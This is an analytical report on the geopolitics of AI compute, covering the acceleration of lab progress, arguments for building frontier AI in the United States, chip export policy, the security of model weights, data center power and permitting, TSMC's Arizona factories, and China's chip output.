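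The most striking evidence of faster progress comes from OpenAI. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code the company had kept out of training (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). From these figures, Cotra and Denain calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

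Human research and more compute are a simpler explanation than capable AI coding agents, though the timing does fit the agents' arrival. OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that two years of ordinary human research then produced gains all at once, while OpenAI also applied more of its available compute to pretraining. The test set was also small, and the ECI shows no matching break. METR researchers suggested in December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

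Evidence from the other leading labs is mixed. O'Shei reports that METR found Anthropic's overall progress had doubled in speed between October 2025 and October 2026, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and a METR researcher inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled staff productivity (METR's *Notes*). But nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were still weak (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Both labs may instead have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

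According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Faster coding therefore does not guarantee faster progress, and AI's effect on progress may be changing quickly.

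If American labs do pull away, the lag in months could be slow to show it. Suppose AI doubles the pace of American algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to ninefold, while Chinese progress stays at threefold and the labs keep their new methods secret. After a year, the American advantage in effective compute would grow from 9 to 27 times. But the lag, measured as the time since American models passed China's current level, would grow only from 11.5 months to 11.7, because they would have passed that level shortly after the acceleration began. After two years, the advantage would be 81 times and the lag still under 16 months.

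## Why do some people want the most capable AI built at home by national firms?

People who want American companies to build the most capable AI in the United States argue mainly from national security. They expect future AI systems to be powerful enough to decide wars, and they want those systems where the US government can protect and control them. Their full argument has five premises:

1. The strongest AI systems will give whoever has them a decisive military and economic advantage.
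2. A government has most control over AI when the data centers are on its territory and belong to its own country's companies.
3. AI chips are scarce, so a chip sold abroad is a chip lost at home.
4. Rivals cannot soon replace those chips with their own.
5. The home country will use its lead well.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. If chips were plentiful, the United States could build the most capable AI at home and still sell chips to everyone. If China could soon make enough good chips itself, refusing to sell it chips would cost American firms revenue and gain little time.

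### Who makes the argument

The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, argue mainly that advanced AI chips are scarce. The bill would give American customers a right of first refusal on these chips before their makers could sell them to China or another country of concern. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it with five cosponsors from both parties so that American technology would strengthen the country before reaching its adversaries, according to *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). One cosponsor, the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren, said Americans should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants" (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). Banks also said the bill would help the United States beat China in AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

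In *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites 2024 reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for the next 12 months and that TSMC had no spare advanced packaging capacity as evidence that AI chips are scarce. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out. Senator Jim Banks was still pressing for it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

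President Trump has gone further than the senators, at least in words. In November 2025 he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States," according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. In the same television interview, he refused to let Nvidia sell its best chips to China (Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025)). S&P Global (2025) found that industry and policy experts could not tell whether or how the government would enforce such a limit. No general ban followed, and foreign buyers can still get advanced chips, with a license where the rules require one. In his latest remark, in December 2026, he said more narrowly that two coming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not have them (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026)).

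Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the most powerful AI will probably arrive before it catches up. He therefore opposes selling China any chips, chipmaking tools or data centers. But he wants the lead to belong to a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies, a weaker demand than building everything at home. Anthropic needs chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the policy he recommends.

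Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most explicit argument about location in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI developers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, within the decade. He compares having chip factories abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and having the AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He would accept data centers in close democratic allies but not in Middle Eastern dictatorships.

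Aschenbrenner disagrees with Amodei about China's chips. He argued in 2024 that China could make good enough chips with older factory technology, build power plants faster than the United States and steal American training methods. Production figures so far support Amodei's view. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts China's AI chip output in 2026 at 1% to 2% of the American level.

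### Would the advantage be decisive?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI could become a military lead. AI that can do research would run as billions of copies, each smarter than the best human scientists. They would work on weapons, robots and factories, and could fit decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could matter as much as the coalition's lead in technology did.

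Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as everyone else. He doubts that other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled these people and the others had no equivalent.

Both arguments depend on turning research into working weapons quickly. The coalition in 1991 had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, while a country with better AI would still need to test and manufacture its designs. Aschenbrenner acknowledges such delays but expects automated factories to shorten them. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, because a losing country could still threaten to use them. Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI could find hidden submarines and disable a rival's nuclear forces. Amodei is less sure but considers the possibility too dangerous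 to ignore. If nuclear deterrence survives, a lead in AI would still be valuable but would probably not let one country dominate the rest.

The economic advantage could also be large. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might raise growth to 10–20% a year. If one country grew 15% a year and its rival grew 3%, the first country's economy would grow by nearly three-quarters relative to the rival's in five years. That assumes the rival cannot use similar AI. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so keeping the benefits in one country would be difficult.

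### Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets the finished model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

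Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research, because China could use it to build stronger models and erase the American lead. Physical access makes theft easier. In a side-channel attack, for example, a spy measures a machine's power use or electromagnetic signals to work out secret data it is processing. A data center at home lets the government and the company control who gets near the hardware.

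Building AI at home protects much less against hackers and dishonest employees. Aschenbrenner describes a Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing AI code by copying source files into a notes app on a company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner also worried about security practice at the labs. In 2024, Google DeepMind rated its own protection at level 0 on a scale where level 4 was the minimum for resisting the most capable governments. That rating is more than two years old, and the labs may have improved since.

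*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that even data centers in the United States may be unsafe, because their Chinese-made components could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. It says that moving production of these components to the United States would take years, and recommends going ahead anyway with protections that have their own drawbacks.

Keeping only the training at home would also leave a security gap, because every data center that serves a model to users needs a copy of its weights. A company that trains in Texas and serves customers from Abu Dhabi has to protect the weights in both places. To keep them secure, a government would therefore have to restrict where companies run their best models as well as where they train them.

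### Legal reach

A host government can inspect and tax a data center, make its operator work with local partners, and require certain data to stay in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a company is easier to bargain with once it has sunk money into a building. Hosting also protects the government's own use of AI, since a military that depends on foreign data centers could lose access to them in a crisis.

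Who owns a data center matters as well as where it is. If Microsoft has a data center in Kenya, Microsoft operates it, the chips come from abroad, and the Kenyan government does not automatically control the models that run there. Those models also need frequent updates from their developers to stay competitive. A government therefore has more control when both the data center and its owner are at home than when only one of them is.

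The United States can still restrict who rents computing power at many foreign sites because it controls chip supply, as its November 2026 rules on remote access do (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). A domestic site is therefore less important for keeping chips away from China than the ability to block future shipments. It matters more when officials need to enter the building, cut its electricity or protect it from attack.

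### Attack and seizure abroad

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's military also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, the G42 site that OpenAI uses. Many ordinary insurance policies do not cover war damage. By one estimate, $100 million in war coverage in the Gulf cost about $260,000 before the fighting and $5 million after it began.

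Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what the war might do to investment by modelling a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. Without war risk, the project was worth 3.5% more over its lifetime in the Emirates than in the United States. They then tried two scenarios:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Added cost of construction, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
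| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of the Emirati site compared with an American one | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

These losses are small enough that a company short of electricity at home might still build in the Gulf. The estimates are rough because data on the war's effects are scarce, and they cover only the owner's returns. If an attack destroyed a large cluster during an important training run, the country relying on that model could lose much more than the owner. This gives a government a reason to influence where companies build.

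The host government could also take over a site. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to grow as AI becomes more powerful, and thinks even an unspoken threat to do so would give a host influence over the United States. Amodei takes the risk seriously but ranks it below the danger from China, because most such hosts have no companies that can develop frontier models, so they could run AI at large scale on seized chips but could not improve it much.

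Seized chips would also lose importance quickly, because at recent growth rates a site that received no new chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share of the world's computing power within a year. A seizure would therefore be most dangerous just as AI became decisive, which is the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind. Amodei thinks that foreign data centers pose little risk unless they are very large, and that those controlled by companies from democratic countries could even help against China.

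### Jobs and tax

A data center brings its host construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue, but much of the money goes elsewhere. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the upfront cost, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and most of its expensive parts come from Asia. Construction, engineering, cooling and electrical systems account for the rest.

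Governments also often give up part of the tax. Typical US state incentives are worth about $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt data center. In India, a 20-year tax holiday could save the owner of a similar site more than half a billion dollars. This competition between governments lets companies keep much of the tax that the hosts hoped to collect.

The tax argument becomes stronger if AI replaces many workers. Governments would collect less from wages and would need to tax corporate profits instead, which is hard for a country that only imports AI services. This is also a reason to want the companies at home, not just data centers, because a data center's profits may go to a foreign owner.

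### The case for selling widely

Critics of putting domestic buyers first want the rest of the world to keep using American chips. Customers who buy Nvidia chips write software for them and train their engineers on them, which makes switching expensive. Their purchases also help pay for Nvidia's next designs. If the United States turns these customers away, they may buy from China's Huawei, which would gain the revenue and the software developers.

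David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, would judge each export control by whether it raises America's share of the world market. He warned that developing countries could be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's systems within five years. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a critique from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that controls encourage foreign manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts. The US government would then also lose legal power over those products.

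CSIS makes three other objections to the GAIN AI Act: it would restrict older chips that the government already considers safe enough to sell, its paperwork could delay deliveries to American as well as foreign customers, and American buyers did not face a shortage. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to supply other countries, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips. Nvidia earns money from foreign sales, just as Anthropic gains from limits on its Chinese competitors, so neither company is neutral. Chip availability also changes with the supply of parts, so statements from 2025 cannot establish whether there will be a shortage in later years.

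Two other think tanks reached similar conclusions about the bill. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warns that it could damage the global market for American chips. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* recommends expanding domestic capacity instead of giving domestic buyers priority.

Amodei replies that China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does, so American sales would only help Chinese AI companies in the meantime. He compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. His argument is strong for China but not for most other customers. Sacks's example concerned developing countries, where refusing to sell could send buyers to Huawei without keeping many chips from the Chinese military. A government could refuse to sell to China and sell freely elsewhere without contradiction,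 as long as it could stop other customers from reselling the chips to China or renting Chinese users remote access to them.

Foreign sales can also bring political influence. US pressure made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, which would not have worked if G42 had depended on Huawei for chips. But selling chips does not ensure that customers use American AI, since Chinese open-weight models also run on Nvidia hardware.

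The Trump administration has tried to restrict and promote AI exports at the same time. Trump said in July 2025 that the greatest threat was losing the race and forcing partners to use a rival's technology. By November 2026 his administration was preparing to name more than two dozen companies, reportedly including Nvidia, to a program offering conditional federal help with AI exports, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

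### Power and capital from abroad

Foreign sites can add computing power faster than American companies could build it at home. The Middle East Institute argues that data centers in the Gulf would multiply American AI capacity because they would use American technology and work with American firms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated before the war that large projects there take about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. Gulf governments can also order state-owned utilities to serve data centers first.

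The Gulf's electricity supply is still limited. The planned campus in the Emirates would need five gigawatts, and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics* calculates that this would take a tenth as much gas as the Emirati supplier ADNOC now provides. Running all year, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or more than 5% of the electricity all the Gulf countries produced in 2023. The United States produced more than five times as much as the Gulf.

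Supporters of domestic building see the Gulf's offers of cheap power and investment as a reason to build more at home. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* treats the offers as competition and argues that the United States should make it easier to build the most advanced data centers domestically. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer building across a broader group of democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has cool weather and wind, and Norway's government fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Allied sites would reduce the risk of seizure and spread the risk of attack, though several of these countries build more slowly than the Emirates. Including allies also fits Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's aims better than requiring everything to be in the United States.

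### Would a secure lead make AI safer?

Amodei argues that a lead over China would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully. A developer that is far ahead can stop to investigate a dangerous behavior without losing first place. He told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that if the two countries were level, each would have good reason to keep advancing the technology and little would restrain either. He thinks restricting chips and chipmaking tools might gain a few years, and democracies could use some of that time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks a two-year lead would leave room for caution that a two-month lead would not.

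The current lead is short by that standard. Estimates in late 2026 put Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might need to pause for six months at a critical point, which would use up the whole lead on the lowest estimate and two-thirds of it on the highest. Even doubling the American advantage in compute would add less than four months to the lead at recent rates of progress, and the lead could disappear if model weights were stolen.

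A national lead also does not stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei would address this with common legal rules for AI companies in democracies, but he acknowledges that US policymakers have mostly rejected even modest proposals. Without such rules, an American competitor could overtake a company that paused, even if China were far behind.

Trying to secure a lead could also speed up the race. If American leaders say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, Chinese leaders have a strong reason to hurry, steal the technology or sabotage American data centers. Aschenbrenner himself expects arms control to fail in a close race because each side would fear falling behind permanently. Phillips-Robins and colleagues try to avoid this by calling for a shift in relative progress, not a faster buildout overall. But their main domestic proposals, faster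 permits and grid connections, would speed up construction.

The premise that the home country will use its lead well is the hardest to support with evidence. Amodei ranks abuse by democratic governments second only to the danger from the Chinese Communist Party, and he also lists AI companies, including his own, as a threat. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that governments already use the national interest to justify subsidies and export controls that benefit the dominant AI firms. In the 2026 retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a strong security response from the government, but it loosened export controls and companies made commercial deals abroad.

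## Can the United States supply the power, sites and chips at home?

The United States does not yet make a complete frontier AI chip. TSMC's factory in Arizona produces processors for Nvidia, but they go to Taiwan for packaging. Electricity is the more immediate problem for many sites, because connecting a large data center to the grid can take longer than building it. Companies have so far worked around the wait well enough to keep most new AI chips in the country.

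### How much electricity AI needs

The research firm Gartner expects American data centers to use about 204 terawatt-hours in 2026, or about 5% of the country's electricity, TechRadar reports. AI accounts for a third of that use. Gartner expects data center use worldwide to grow from 565 terawatt-hours in 2026 to more than 1,200 in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. If the American share stayed at 36%, US data centers would use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice the 2026 figure. Such forecasts are uncertain. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the typical AI task keeps changing, and that cheaper AI can raise total energy use if people use much more of it.

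Holding 70% of the world's AI computing power would take far more electricity than Gartner's forecast suggests. Epoch AI added up the rated power of the chips that the main AI chipmakers sold through 2025, multiplied by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, and got about 30 gigawatts. Suppose the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year for three years, as quarterly chip sales have recently done. Chips also do about 40% more work per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At the end of 2028, the American share would need:

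30 GW × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)<sup>3</sup> × 0.7 ≈ 120 GW

The same share needed 21 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the United States would have to add about 99, more than three times New York state's peak demand. It would add about 17 gigawatts in 2026, 29 in 2027 and 53 in 2028. If the installed total instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its average rate since 2022, the country would need about 275 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

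The answer depends heavily on the efficiency assumption and would be about 330 gigawatts without it. Data on individual sites support the assumption. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for electric power every ten months, so computing per watt has risen 43% a year.

These figures overstate what data centers consume, because Epoch AI counts every chip at its maximum draw and includes chips that are not yet running. Gartner's estimate of power use by American AI in 2026 works out to an average of less than 8 gigawatts. But a utility has to be ready for a site's peak demand, so the higher figures are closer to what companies must secure.

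Other forecasters seem to expect AI to grow more slowly. McKinsey projects 156 gigawatts of demand from data centers in 2030, The Information reports, while the calculation above gives 171 gigawatts worldwide for AI alone in 2028. Either the growth of AI computing power will slow or McKinsey's projection is too low.

### Getting power without waiting for the grid

Before a large data center can use grid power, the grid operator studies whether existing lines and power plants can serve it. If they can't, the site may have to wait for new ones. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia's data center district, said in 2024 that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years. But the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

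A company would rather pay double for electricity than wait for power, because idle hardware costs it much more. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.9 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site's computing hardware costs about $30 billion. If the hardware loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for a year costs $6 billion.

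Many companies therefore generate electricity on site with gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells, and connect to the grid later or not at all. xAI used gas turbines to start its first Memphis site quickly. A company that does this still has to wait for a gas pipeline, an air-quality permit and the turbines, but those waits may be shorter than the wait for a grid connection. Batteries can carry a site through a few hours when the grid is short of power. They also smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together.

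Data centers can also connect sooner by promising to use less power when the grid is under strain. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand in the year, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that stayed off the grid for 50 such hours a year would lose less than 0.6% of its running time. Training suits this arrangement because a developer can save a half-trained model and resume later. Federal regulators have approved an interruptible ("non-firm") service for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, expects flexible customers to get power faster.

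These workarounds fit the view of several Epoch AI researchers, who argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. But companies have still built far less than they have planned. OpenAI's Stargate project is due to exceed 9 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, but in April 2026 only 0.3 gigawatts were running, in Abilene, Texas. Six more sites were under construction.

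### Permits, federal land and grid rules

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and to offer them federal land. The order covers, among others, projects that need more than 100 megawatts or at least $500 million of investment. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Building on federal land can spare a developer a local zoning dispute, and some of these sites already have strong power connections. But the policy has contributed little to data center growth so far. The largest campuses running in late 2026, such as New Carlisle and Colossus 2, are on private land, where state and local officials issue most of the permits.

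Grid rules affect many more projects. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to reform or justify their terms for connecting large users, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the commission did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted.

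PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, sought permission to cut supply to large users that had not arranged for new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026)). In November, PJM proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible power use or on data centers bringing their own supply (Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026)). By the end of November, FERC's June orders had led to proposals but not yet to faster connections.

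### Local opposition and money

Faster federal procedures do not help a company that cannot get local approval. According to a headline in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, some local governments have temporarily banned new data centers, and opponents have sued to overturn the bans as unconstitutional. More states are also setting special electricity tariffs for very large users, often to keep the cost of new power lines and plants off household bills. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a former congressman says that in polls, 70% to 90% of Americans are skeptical of AI. He doubts that voters will accept power plants near their homes for a technology they expect to take their jobs.

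Money is a looser limit for now. American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The five hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing only 23%. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that on those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon issued bonds.

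Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. An article in The Information introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies calls capital the main bottleneck. Both can be right, because these smaller companies have less cash than the hyperscalers and depend more on lenders.

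The next three years would be harder to finance. Nvidia's chief executive has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, so the 99 gigawatts in the calculation above could cost $5 trillion, or about $1.7 trillion a year. That annual spending would be two and a half times what American companies are spending in 2026. Investors may provide the money if AI revenue keeps growing several-fold a year, but probably not if that growth slows.

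### What the Arizona factories make

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the main American source of advanced AI processors. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer and denser circuits. The timetable below combines Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, with GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026):

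| Factory | Status |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4 nm chips and contributing to TSMC's profits |
| Second | Equipment due from late 2026; volume production of 3 nm chips due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on December 4, 2026; no public production date |

TSMC's first Arizona factory produced some of Nvidia's GB300 processors in July 2026. TSMC then flew them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, found that every Arizona-made Blackwell processor took the same route. Some chips then return to the United States for assembly into servers, since Foxconn has a plant for GB300 servers in Houston and Wistron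 has assembly lines in Dallas. Air freight costs little compared with the value of the chips, but a blockade of Taiwan would stop Arizona's processors from becoming usable accelerators.

TSMC's Arizona plants are also a generation behind its plants in Taiwan. Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, use a 3 nm process and were already shipping in autumn 2026, about a year before TSMC expects to make 3 nm chips in volume in Arizona. TSMC plans to bring still newer processes there by 2028 and to build two advanced packaging plants, according to 凤凰网's *美国造了个寂寞！首片美国造GB300下线* (2026).

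American packaging and memory are unlikely to be available in large volumes before 2028. Amkor said in 2025 that its Arizona packaging plant would start production in early 2028. SK Hynix planned to start mass production of high-bandwidth memory at a packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028, but the memory dies would come from South Korea. Micron expected its new Idaho factory to produce its first memory wafers in 2027, though a new factory usually takes many more months to reach full output.

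Even complete American factories would need foreign supplies. American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*).

### Subsidies and the chip tariff

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $50 billion to expand American chipmaking. At the time, the United States had none of the world's capacity for the most complex processors, while Taiwan had 92%, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank. Producing chips in America often costs over 25% more than in Taiwan, SemiWiki reports, and the subsidies help cover the difference. Campanella and Haigh (2025) cite an industry forecast that the investments planned by then would give the United States almost 30% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nm by 2032. TSMC's first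 Arizona factory is the clearest result so far for AI. But the Commerce Department concluded in a December 2025 report that the country fully made only about 10% of the chips it needed, counting all kinds, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

That report led to a tariff that does little for American factories. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. It covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, among others. It exempts chips imported for American data centers, repairs, research, startups and consumer uses outside data centers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority*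 (2026).

The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. It came one day after BIS eased the rules on selling H200s to China and appears to have been a condition of those sales, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). American data center operators pay no tariff on chips from Taiwan, so they have no new reason to buy chips made in Arizona instead. GHY's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232* says the government might add broader tariffs and a program to offset them for companies that manufacture in the United States.

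The threat of those broader tariffs may have done more to attract investment than the tariff itself. TSMC's commitment to Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion (Faisal 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but TSMC kept to its own figure. The plan grew under both Trump and Biden, amid subsidies, tariff threats and booming demand for AI chips, so it is hard to credit any one policy.

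### What a Taiwan crisis would do

Bloomberg Economics modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and estimated that it would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that China's economy would shrink by 11% and America's by 6.6%. ITIF cites US International Trade Commission research on a less extreme disruption, in which a major break in the chip trade with Taiwan raises American prices for logic chips, the class that includes processors, by 59%. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and industry representatives had to respond to the loss of Taiwan's chips and found no good short-term options.

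A shock to chip supply would probably hurt China's economy more than America's. In October 2026 Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. Carey modelled a disruption in Taiwan and an economic decoupling using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. These tables can also show indirect dependence. If electronic controls make up 10% of a carmaker's costs, and chips make up 20% of the control maker's costs, then the carmaker depends on chips for 2% of its costs, even if it never buys one itself. Adding up these chains across the economy gives a country's total exposure.

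The result is probably because Chinese factories build so much of the world's electronics. But input-output tables measure spending, so they can miss the damage when the lack of a $5 chip stops a factory from finishing a $40,000 car. In the Bloomberg model, which also covers the other effects of a war, China still loses more, but only 1.7 times as much.

How much a country's whole economy depends on Taiwan's chip production is a poor guide to how much its AI industry does. American AI companies get nearly all their processors from TSMC, while factories in mainland China now make Huawei's. Losing Taiwan's chip production would therefore stop most of the growth in American AI computing power, but it would not quickly end the American lead, because American companies would keep the chips they already had and China makes few of its own.

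### Which limit comes first?

Chip production is the tightest limit on American AI growth in late 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption," and cites a similar remark from Broadcom. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found in March 2026 that orders for processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging far exceeded supply, and that some customers were offering twice the normal price. Gartner names power as the main constraint, but companies would have little reason to pay double for chips they could not power.

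Chipmakers are slow to relieve the shortage. A new factory takes years and costs billions of dollars, and CNAS notes that chipmakers remember overbuilding after earlier surges in demand. As they expand, power could become a tighter limit than chips. By the calculation above, the United States would need three times as much new power for AI in 2028 as in 2026.

American companies can't escape the chip shortage by building abroad, because a data center in Norway or the Emirates has to wait for the same chips. But a power shortage would push them to take their chips to a country with spare electricity. There is little sign of that yet, since the American share of new AI computing power was above its recent average in the first half of 2026. If American grid connections are still slow when chips become easier to get, probably in 2028 or later, companies will have a much stronger reason to build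 abroad.

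## Could other countries build rival capacity?

No other country is likely to match American AI computing power before 2030. China is the only rival that makes its own AI chips in large numbers. According to Epoch AI, its leading chip designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Gulf states, Europe, India and South Korea have announced many gigawatts of data centers, but most of these would run on American-designed chips.

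### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

Nvidia supplies roughly 60% of the world's AI compute, and Huawei supplies about 80% of the compute from Chinese chip designers. If those proportions hold in 2026, Chinese designers will supply about 3% of the AI compute added that year. Chinese companies held about 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so their share will fall unless they keep getting foreign chips.

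Huawei's tightest limit is memory. Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 by working out which memory Huawei could get for each chip:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
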